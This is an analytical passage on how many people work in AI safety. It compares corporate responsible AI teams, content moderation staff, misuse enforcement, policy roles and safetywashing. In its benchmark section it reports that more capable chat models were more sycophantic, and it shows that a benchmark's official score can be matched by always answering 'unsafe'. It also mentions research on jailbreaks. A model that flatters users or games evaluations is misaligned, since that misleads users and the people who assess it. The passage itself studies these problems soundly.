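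Later reports make the program harder to size. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a community that includes executives, "champions" in product divisions, researchers, engineers and a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The "People and processes" section of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar structure but gives no headcount.

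The best-known figure for Google is a planned headcount. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) reported that the company would double its responsible AI team to 200 researchers in the coming years, which implies that it had about 100 at the time. Google also promised a larger budget, but Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported that it gave no timeline or funding figures. A year later, some former team members had seen little progress, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). An estimate that uses 200 for Google may therefore include people the company never hired.

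Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported in January 2024 that about 30 people had carried out more than 500 reviews in a year. Google then moved 90% of these people to its trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. An estimator counting responsible AI staff would miss those who moved unless the count also included trust and safety.

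### How much of the work is legal compliance

Google's review team was in the company's office of compliance and integrity, according to OODA Loop's brief on the WIRED story. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI advises other teams on legal and regulatory requirements. To prepare for the European Union's AI Act, Microsoft sent its engineers questions to identify uses the law prohibits. It also changed customer contracts and wrote guidance for its sales staff. The following year, Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

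But the program also reviews uses that could seriously affect people's lives, such as systems that decide who gets priority for health care. It handled more than 450 such cases from July 2025 through June 2026. Some of these reviews probably serve both purposes, since regulators worry about many of the same uses.

A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey gives a rough idea of how other organizations assign responsibility for AI governance. In 2025, information security was mainly responsible at 21% of them, risk and compliance at 19%, and legal departments at 6%. Another 17% had roles created specifically for AI governance. Only 12% reported that no regulation influenced their responsible AI practices. The survey left out China, and it doesn't show how staff divide their time.

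The report's underlying chart shows that the share of organizations giving AI governance roles the main responsibility rose from 14% to 17%. One of the report's highlights misstates this, saying that such roles "grew 17%" in 2025. Neither figure measures growth in the number of people in these roles.

Compliance work can reduce harm. If a lawyer finds that a product could be used for illegal social scoring and the company changes the product, people benefit even if the company only wanted to avoid a fine. The review could count as safety work under a content-based rule, but probably not under an intent-based one. The case for counting contract changes is weaker, because a clause forbidding customers to misuse a product may do little for the public unless someone enforces it.

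### Adding the programs to a headcount

McAleese's estimate of 1,100 FTEs for the whole field is a useful starting point. The figures below come from different years, and some count people while others count FTEs, so the results are approximate.

| Added to McAleese's 1,100 | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 129 full-time staff | 1,229 | 12% |
| 300 FTEs at Microsoft | 1,400 | 27% |
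| All 400 people in Microsoft's community | 1,500 | 36% |
| The same 400 people and Google's planned 200 | 1,700 | 55% |

Other companies could add far more people. If 10,000 companies resembled those in the Stanford HAI survey, 1,700 would give the main responsibility for AI governance to a role created for it. If these companies each had one full-time person in that role, they would add more people than McAleese counted in the entire field.

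Responsible AI budgets could have a similar effect on spending estimates. Among surveyed organizations with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. At that rate, 100 such companies would invest over $1 billion, more than philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024 by Coefficient Giving's figures. The corporate money also pays for software and legal services, so an estimator would need to know what each company bought before counting it as safety spending.

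## Content moderation and trust and safety

Trust and safety departments, like the one that took in most of Google's Responsible Innovation team, remove terrorist videos, block scam advertisements, close fake accounts and handle appeals. Including their staff would greatly increase a count of the AI safety field. Meta alone reports about 40,000 people working on safety and security, 36 times McAleese's estimate for the whole field.

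### What Meta's figures cover

Facebook's figure of 40,000 people working on safety and security first appeared in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), published shortly before the company changed its name to Meta. The company also reported investing more than $13 billion in "teams and technology" for this purpose since 2016. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reports that a spokesman confirmed the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content. The figure had been just over 35,000 in October 2019.

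Four years later, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) again put the team at "around 40,000". The figure is round and hadn't changed in four years, so it is probably not a careful count. Meta also doesn't say how many of these people are moderators, engineers or security staff, or how many work full-time on safety. Some belong to teams that look for possible abuses while a product is still in development.

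The spending figures are harder to reconcile. A later page, Meta's *Preventing election interference*, raises the total since 2016 to more than $20 billion. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada put it at more than $50 billion, according to openparliament.ca (2024), which publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings. The original $13 billion works out at about $2.7 billion a year. After reaching $13 billion, Meta would have had to spend about $12 billion a year to reach $50 billion by October 2024. Meta may have started including other kinds of spending, or the official may have misspoken.

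Even at $2.7 billion a year, Meta's spending is roughly four to six times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's figures. But that money pays for moderators, software and security of every kind, and outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns harm from AI.

### Moderators in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act provides better figures on moderators. The largest platforms must report every six months on their moderation teams, including the languages they work in (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*).

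Meta's report for the first half of 2025 lists Facebook and Instagram reviewers by official EU language, and the counts add up to 7,932. About two-thirds work in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 343 for Italian, even though Facebook has more users in Italy than in Spain. This is probably because the Spanish and Portuguese teams cover the whole world, so many of their reviewers probably spend most of their time on posts from Latin America.

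The 7,932 is therefore higher than the workforce that Europe alone requires and lower than Meta's worldwide total. Meta reviews content in more than 80 languages, while the EU has only 24 official ones. About 4,600 more reviewers handle content such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language. Adding them brings the number of reviewers to about 12,500, less than a third of the 40,000. The rest must be reviewers in other languages and staff who do other work, but Meta doesn't give the split.

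These numbers have been falling. The trade publication Social Media Today reports that Meta's count of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 figures to about 5,900 in its next report. It also reports that TikTok's count fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026. In those six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

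In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, as The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported. The change will take a "few years", and people will still handle the riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the newer tools use large language models and that companies such as Accenture have supplied the moderators.

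### Which of this work concerns harm from AI

Trust and safety includes moderating what people post, using AI to do that moderation, and policing the misuse of AI models. Under most definitions, only the last is mainly about harm from AI systems.

Content moderators mostly deal with harm that people were doing to each other long before AI, such as death threats. A small part of their work does reduce harm from AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, for example, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

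One could also argue that AI is involved in nearly all harm on social media, because it chooses which posts people see. That is a good reason to count engineers who stop a ranking system from promoting dangerous posts, but a weaker reason to count moderators, since deleting a post doesn't change how the system ranks the next one.

AI moderation uses AI to limit harm caused mostly by people. Meta's software looks for copies of material that reviewers have already banned, while its AI models classify posts that nobody has seen before. Depending on the result, the software may remove a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made 81% of these removals, including 99% of those for spam but only 11% of those for violence and incitement.

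ETO does not count research that uses AI on independent problems, such as crime. This rule applies only to articles, but the same reasoning would exclude engineers who build software to catch scammers.

The people who check moderation software have a better claim to be doing AI safety work. Before Meta launches a new moderation model, it records what the model would have done and has reviewers assess the results. After launch, Meta tracks how often it restores content that the software had removed or restricted. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Not every restoration means the software made a mistake, and Maltese has few speakers, so the gap may not mean much. But someone investigating whether the software treats Maltese speakers unfairly would be studying possible bias in an AI system, which ETO counts as safety research.

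In practice, it's hard to separate moderators who help train AI models from other moderators, because a single decision can both remove a post and improve a model. When Meta's reviewers remove a post, they record which rule it broke, and Meta uses those records to train its models.

Policing misuse, or stopping people from using an AI model to do harm, counts as AI safety work under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, but not under a definition limited to unintended harm.

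### How AI companies police misuse

Anthropic's Safeguards team does this work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The company's usage rules cover areas such as child safety, elections and finance, according to Digital Watch's *How Anthropic trains and tests Claude for safe use*.

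Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how an investigation works. Software, enforcement staff or outside partners detect suspicious activity. Investigators then study what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, identify them. The company bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its defenses. Child protection can follow the same steps. For example, if investigators find someone trying to get sexual material about children from a model, they can ban that person and help engineers recognize similar requests. Unlike training a model to refuse such requests, a ban removes the user without changing the model.

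Much of this would be familiar to trust and safety staff elsewhere. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence previously built the trust and safety organization at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

But some of the work is close to safety research. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic announced a ten-person Safeguards research team that studies jailbreaks, automated ways of attacking models, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. An estimator who excluded Safeguards as an ordinary trust and safety department would miss these researchers, but counting the whole department would include people whose main job is to close accounts that break the rules.

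### OpenAI's banned influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two propaganda campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign ran a supposed research center in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one with almost two million Facebook followers.

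During protests in Bolivia, the Russian campaign released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4, while most campaigns it tracks get a 1 or 2.

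One argument for counting the investigation as AI safety work is that an AI system helped produce the forgeries and the bans took that help away. The International AI Safety Report also covers manipulation and criminal uses of AI-generated content.

Others would call it an ordinary part of running a service, because any online company has to remove customers who abuse its product. Facebook had removed more than 150 covert influence operations by September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI observed that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Much of what the Russian group's research center published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

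A ban also leaves the model unchanged, and the operators may be able to go elsewhere. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use several AI models at different stages of their work. The impact ratings describe how far a whole campaign reached, so they don't show how much ChatGPT contributed or how much harm the bans prevented.

OpenAI's labels don't help either. OpenAI filed the October report under "Safety" on its website, the earlier one under "Security", and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) under "Global Affairs".

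The case for including this work in a broad count is stronger. Investigators who stop people from misusing AI reduce harm from it, much as police who stop drunk drivers reduce harm from cars. This is true even if they don't make the models safer and the kind of misuse is older than AI. Whether the work belongs in a narrow count should depend on what the investigators are looking for. Investigating propaganda about Ukraine wouldn't usually qualify, but catching someone who wants help with a biological weapon would. If one team does both, an estimator needs to know how it divides its time.

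### What each activity adds to a total

There seems to be no public figure for the number of people who police the misuse of AI models, so the table uses a guess of 100 to 1,000 across the industry. These enforcement staff could account for some of the gap between Olson's second-hand count of AI company staff and McAleese's. The table's range for the people who build and check Meta's AI moderation, 500 to 4,000, is also a guess.

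The last row uses Meta's own figures. The low total adds only the 5,900 moderators in its latest EU report, and the high total also adds the rest of the 40,000.

| Work counted | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Also policing the misuse of AI models | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Also building and checking Meta's AI moderation | 1,700 | 6,100 |
| Also moderating posts at Meta | 7,600 | 42,100 |

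Counting the policing of misuse might add a tenth to McAleese's estimate or nearly double it. Including all three activities brings the total to between seven and 38 times that estimate. The high total overcounts Meta's moderators because the 40,000 includes security staff and others who don't review posts. The low total leaves out most of Meta's reviewers outside the EU. Neither total includes TikTok or any other platform, and both add FTEs to headcounts that may include part-time workers.

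If moderators were included, changes in their numbers would also dominate any estimate of the field's growth. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 2,616 between October 2024 and its latest report, more than twice the number of people McAleese counted in the entire AI safety field. Even if every organization on McAleese's list had doubled its staff over the same period, a total that included these moderators would have fallen. An estimate in dollars could rise instead if platforms spent more on AI moderation than they saved on moderators.

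## Governance, advocacy, field-building and operations staff

Many people in AI safety write policy, enforce laws, campaign, train newcomers, give out grants or run payroll, and never build or test a model. Excluding these non-technical workers would remove almost half of McAleese's total (about 500 of 1,100 FTEs) and more than half of its growth between the 2022 and 2025 estimates (400 of 700 FTEs).

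The main kinds of work are:

- Policy researchers study questions such as which tests a government should require before a company releases a model.
- Regulators write and enforce rules. The European AI Office can demand documents from AI companies, order them to fix problems and fine them, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).
- Advocates try to change laws or public opinion.
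- Field-builders recruit and train people through courses, fellowships, events and shared offices.
- Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation pays for.
- Operations staff handle hiring, contracts and budgets for everyone else.

### McAleese's non-technical table

The non-technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has 45 organizations and 489 FTEs. Adding up the rows by category gives these subtotals:

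| Category | Organizations | FTEs | Largest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office, 50 |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 25 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI, 20 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI, 20 |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative, 5 |

GovAI, a policy research center, is the second-largest row overall with 40 FTEs, and McAleese put it under governance. There is no category for grantmaking, field-building or operations. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, appears under research with 15 FTEs. The subtotals are therefore only a rough guide to what people do.

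A researcher at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought only about a quarter of the center's 25 FTEs should count. The center covers a wide range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, only some of which concern the governance of very advanced AI. Counting about 6 FTEs instead of 25 would lower the non-technical total from 489 to about 470.

McAleese replied that each figure already included a guess at the fraction of staff who worked on AI safety, and offered to lower the center's figure. This makes the recalculation less certain, because if the 25 was already a fraction of a larger staff, a quarter of the whole staff would be more than 6.

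Correcting one row barely changes the total, but the researcher expected the same problem at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace, the AI Now Institute and CSET would lower the non-technical total by 56, or 11%.

The guessed fraction matters most for the European AI Office. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a combined 71 for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. An estimator could defend any of the three:

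| Staff counted at the AI Office | Office | Non-technical total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | 40 | 479 |
| Safety and compliance units | 71 | 510 |
| Whole office | 140 | 579 |

Recent hiring explains little of the gap between McAleese's figure of 50 for the EU AI Office and its full staff of 140, because the office already had more than 125 staff when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. For a narrow count, 40 is probably the best of the three figures. The office also enforces rules that have little to do with catastrophe, such as one requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy.

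### Organizations that fit both tables

McAleese's table lists the whole EU AI Office as non-technical, although most staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds. The Commission's hiring call sought technology specialists to develop benchmarks and evaluate models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, but McAleese assigned it 50 technical and 25 governance FTEs.

Six organizations appear in both tables: the UK institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their staff aren't counted twice if McAleese divided them correctly between the tables. The technical table lists MIRI as having closed in 2024, while the other lists it as an advocacy group founded that year.

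The non-technical table also lists 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic. A commenter had asked why the list included only some AI companies, and McAleese promised to add more.

Field-building is harder to classify as technical or non-technical. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team as examples. All four are in McAleese's technical table, with 53 FTEs between them. Counting them as non-technical would leave 551 technical and 542 non-technical FTEs.

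Other field-builders are in neither table, including 80,000 Hours itself and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has only seven staff, so its absence hardly affects the total. But 80,000 Hours says nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs. That would be about 90% of everyone McAleese counted, and it seems unlikely that one training organization has taught so much of the field. Either McAleese missed a lot of people or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job.

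80,000 Hours uses BlueDot to argue that field-builders multiply their impact. If BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, its seven staff would be responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers. The 10% is only an illustration, but this may be a good reason to fund BlueDot. Counting its staff as 100 people, however, would count some people twice, because a complete headcount already includes the people they trained.

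### Should policy work count?

80,000 Hours defines AI safety as any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including policy. The Emerging Technology Observatory leaves out most policy research, but some governance research can qualify if it concerns measures that directly affect how a system performs in use, such as training its users. A study of whether training helps nurses catch a diagnostic system's mistakes might count, while a comparison of liability laws for those mistakes probably wouldn't.

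The argument for counting policy work is that it may determine whether anyone uses the technical work. Companies may ignore a good method for monitoring AI agents if it is expensive, but a regulator can require all of them to use it.

The argument against counting policy staff is that a rule doesn't itself make a system safer. An order to fix a dangerous model achieves little if no engineer knows how to fix it. Policy staff may also work against one another. Pause AI and an AI company's policy team could be on opposite sides of the same bill, and a headcount would include both.

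The first objection is a weak general reason for exclusion because it applies equally to interpretability research, which most estimators count. Estimators have a better reason to exclude this work if they want to measure only research on how to build safe systems, as ETO does. Taxes and campaigns against smoking have prevented many cancers, so the campaigners belong in a count of people working to prevent cancer, but not in a count of cancer researchers.

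### How national statistics treat support staff

Governments faced a similar problem long ago when they began measuring research and development (R&D). Their statisticians follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a set of guidelines from an international organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its rules sort many of the jobs in this section:

| Work | Does it count as R&D? |
|---|---|
| Research that gives decision makers a thorough understanding of a problem | Yes |
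| Policy advice, legal advice and media relations | No |
| Raising and distributing research grants | No |
| Planning and managing the scientific side of research projects | Yes |
| Accounting for one research team | Yes |
| Accounting or recruitment for a whole organization | No, but its cost can count as research spending |
| Running standard tests | No |
| Inventing better tests | Yes |

Support staff count if they serve a research project directly. An accountant who manages the budget of one large project counts, but someone in central accounting who handles many projects doesn't. The same accountant can therefore be treated differently in a count of people and a count of dollars without inconsistency.

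McAleese's method has no such rule, which probably inflates the count for nonprofits relative to companies. A nonprofit's team page usually includes its finance and recruitment staff, while McAleese counted only particular teams at AI companies. A nonprofit with 12 researchers, 3 people who manage their projects and 5 who handle finance, recruitment and the office would count as 20 if everyone on its team page were included. The same researchers and managers at an AI company would count as 15, even though they would need much the same support. The OECD's rules give 15 in both cases.

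Applying those rules to McAleese's non-technical table would remove at least 100 FTEs:

79 in advocacy + 15 at Open Philanthropy + 6 in whistleblower support and watchdogs = 100

That leaves 389, of which 223 are in governance. Some of those people do research and others give advice or enforce laws, so the non-technical total could be from 166 to 389. Adding McAleese's 604 technical FTEs gives 770 to 993. These totals are approximate, because an advocacy group may employ researchers and a technical organization may employ advocates.

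Other parts of the manual could raise the total. Doctoral students count as researchers if someone pays them to do research, even though they are still learning. AI safety fellows are in a similar position. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 post announcing a training program by the field-building organizations Kairos and Constellation, estimates that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If each worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as McAleese's technical total. The figure could be much lower if many are part-time.

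The *Frascati Manual* is a good model for counting safety research, and its distinction between direct and indirect support would be useful in almost any headcount. But it excludes most advocates and regulators, however much they achieve, so it is poorly suited to counting everyone who tries to prevent harm from AI.

### What organizations were hiring for in 2026

Weronika (2026), a field-building fellow, analyzed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours had advertised over the previous three years. Research was among the main skills in 43% of them, policy in 24% and outreach in 7%. Operations appeared in 19%, but that figure includes older jobs that really called for strategy, so the corrected share may be about 15%. The shares overlap because a job can require several skills.

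Policy skills appeared in 55% of job postings at public institutions, 30% at nonprofits and 14% at AI companies, so a count that left out policy staff would remove a much larger part of public institutions' work than of companies'.

Research and policy are also hard to separate. Of the 890 job postings that listed policy skills, 414 (47%) also listed research skills. If the same share of McAleese's 223 governance FTEs did research, about 104 would count under the OECD's rules, and the total for the field would be around 870. But job postings are weak evidence about existing staff, and a posting that lists both skills may be for a job that involves little research.

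Hard-to-fill jobs can also distort counts based on job advertisements. The Kairos and Constellation post says that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract only zero to five. It draws on the two organizations' experience and anecdotes from others, and they were promoting a program to address the shortage. If they are right, operations jobs stay open longer and employers may advertise them repeatedly, which would make their share of advertisements higher than their share of staff.

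According to the same post, "a few hundred people" do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. McAleese's figures are far more even, at about 500 non-technical and 600 technical FTEs. Much of the difference comes from how each classifies policy researchers. McAleese counts them as non-technical, while the post includes fellowships at GovAI and another policy institute among its research programs. Classification can't explain the post's few thousand researchers, though, because McAleese's two tables total only about 1,100 FTEs.

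A count of researchers might also miss managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says that good managers often don't need to be great researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* adds that growing organizations struggle to hire chief operating officers and program managers. In Weronika's data, only 9% of 349 leadership postings listed research as a main skill, while 52% listed management and 36% listed operations. Counting only people with research skills would leave out many of the people running these organizations. The OECD's rules would include those who plan the research but not those who only handle money and personnel for the whole organization.

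## Relabeling and safety-washing

A count can also change because people change what they call their work. Suppose an estimator finds 1,000 AI safety workers one year and 1,300 the next. Nobody has left, and 200 of the 300 newcomers were doing the same work a year earlier under another name, such as reliability engineering. Measured growth is 30%. If the estimator adds those 200 people to the earlier year, the count grows from 1,200 to 1,300, or 8%.

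Nobody in this example has to have misled anyone. The table separates innocent changes of name from other cases.

| | What happens | What would show it | How to count the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest relabeling | People adopt a name that fits what they already did | Their earlier projects meet the same written definition | Include it in both years |
| Strategic relabeling | People change the name to gain money, recruits or political support | The change follows a new grant program or government, or they describe one project differently to different audiences | Include it in both years if it meets the definition |
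| Safety-washing | People present work as safety work when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties | Tests show that the work makes systems more capable without a larger gain in safety | Exclude it from both years |

Strategic relabeling depends on a motive and safety-washing on an effect, so a project can involve either or both. A company might rename a project to please regulators even though the project does make its models safer. A researcher might believe that a project improves safety and be wrong.

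Safety-washing affects the size of the field more than its growth. If 50 of the 200 relabeled workers in the example do work that doesn't meet the definition, the corrected count rises from 1,150 to 1,250. Both totals are 50 lower, but growth is 9% instead of 8%.

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself as good for the environment. Scholl argued that as the field attracts more money and attention, more people have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects help. One commenter recalled hearing the term often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

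Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but had read only the company's website and hadn't talked to anyone there. Safety-washing is also harder to identify than greenwashing, because people can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers disagree about what makes advanced AI safe. An accusation of safety-washing may only mean that the accuser prefers a different approach.

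### Ren and colleagues' test of safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first systematic test of whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Their method has three steps:

1. They put the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
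2. They calculated the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of benchmark weights that spreads the models out the most. The capabilities score of model i is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and near zero if the rankings have little to do with each other.

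The main results cover 26 chat models. The capabilities score combines 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and captures 71% of the variation among the models' results. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

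| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
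| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety.

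Ren and colleagues give a real example of such reporting. Besides its ambiguous questions, BBQ has a second set, included for comparison, in which the text supplies the answer. Scores on this second set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

The negative figures need a different reading. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is a real decline in behavior. On WMDP, models lose points for knowing dangerous facts, so a model that knows more of everything will do worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks assess potential for harm. By that standard, GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design weapons.

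### What the correlations can't show

A correlation across models shows what a benchmark tracks, but not whether a particular project makes models safer. Suppose two teams each raise a model's TruthfulQA score from 50% to 60%. One trains a larger model. The other trains the existing model not to repeat popular myths, and its capability scores stay the same. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 81.2% in both cases, but the second team has improved truthfulness more than capability.

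Ren and colleagues' own results on calibration illustrate this. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

For a model that always gives the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the Brier score is the sum of calibration error, (p − c)², and refinement, p(1 − p). Lower scores are better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 60%. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but always gives a confidence of 80%, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Model B gets the better score despite being worse calibrated, because it is right more often.

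Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of just calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. But Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. The score can therefore be misleading in a company's announcement of a new model and still be useful in a research paper.

"Safetywashing" argues that telling people to hold the model constant is not enough, because researchers studying corrupted images had proposed measures that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone who uses the existing ones from a count of safety researchers.

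GPQA, for example, contains questions meant to be hard enough to test methods of scalable oversight. A fair test of such a method would measure whether it helps people judge a given model's answers, not whether a bigger model answers more questions. Ren and colleagues argue, however, that many oversight methods amount to repackaged ways of improving general performance. That may be true, but anyone sizing the field would have to examine the methods to find out.

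The correlations also depend on which models are tested. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation might partly reflect that training. If companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and might not hold for later models, but considered them a practical first step toward identifying which safety problems will persist as models improve.

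The individual figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. Treating the models as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and −67% to 3% for BBQ Ambiguous. The true intervals are probably wider because some models come from the same family.

Finally, "half of the benchmarks" does not mean "half of the field", because Ren and colleagues tested only areas with established benchmarks. This left out areas such as transparency, or interpretability, the largest subject in Silva and Oduro's count.

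### Later tests

Larger and newer studies support part of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding some that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relationship with capability was negative. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

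Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently, particularly those for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content. This problem has little to do with capability. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than its subject did. The researchers don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since bias may cover several different things. But someone who used a "bias" score to decide whether a project reduces bias could get a different answer from another benchmark with the same label.

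The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a score that partly reflects reasoning ability can be reported as a safety result. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and both mistakes lower its accuracy score equally. BBQ accuracy was more closely correlated with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

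The choice of score can change the conclusion even within one benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Across 20 models, a score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16 with the same test.

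R-Judge's official score has another weakness. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69

The score of 0.69 beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could match it without making a model better at recognizing danger.

Wang and colleagues also show why we should be cautious about small studies. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records tended to be more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

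*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would predict. An estimator would need this kind of result to defend a project against a charge of safety-washing.

### Company pledges and reorganized teams

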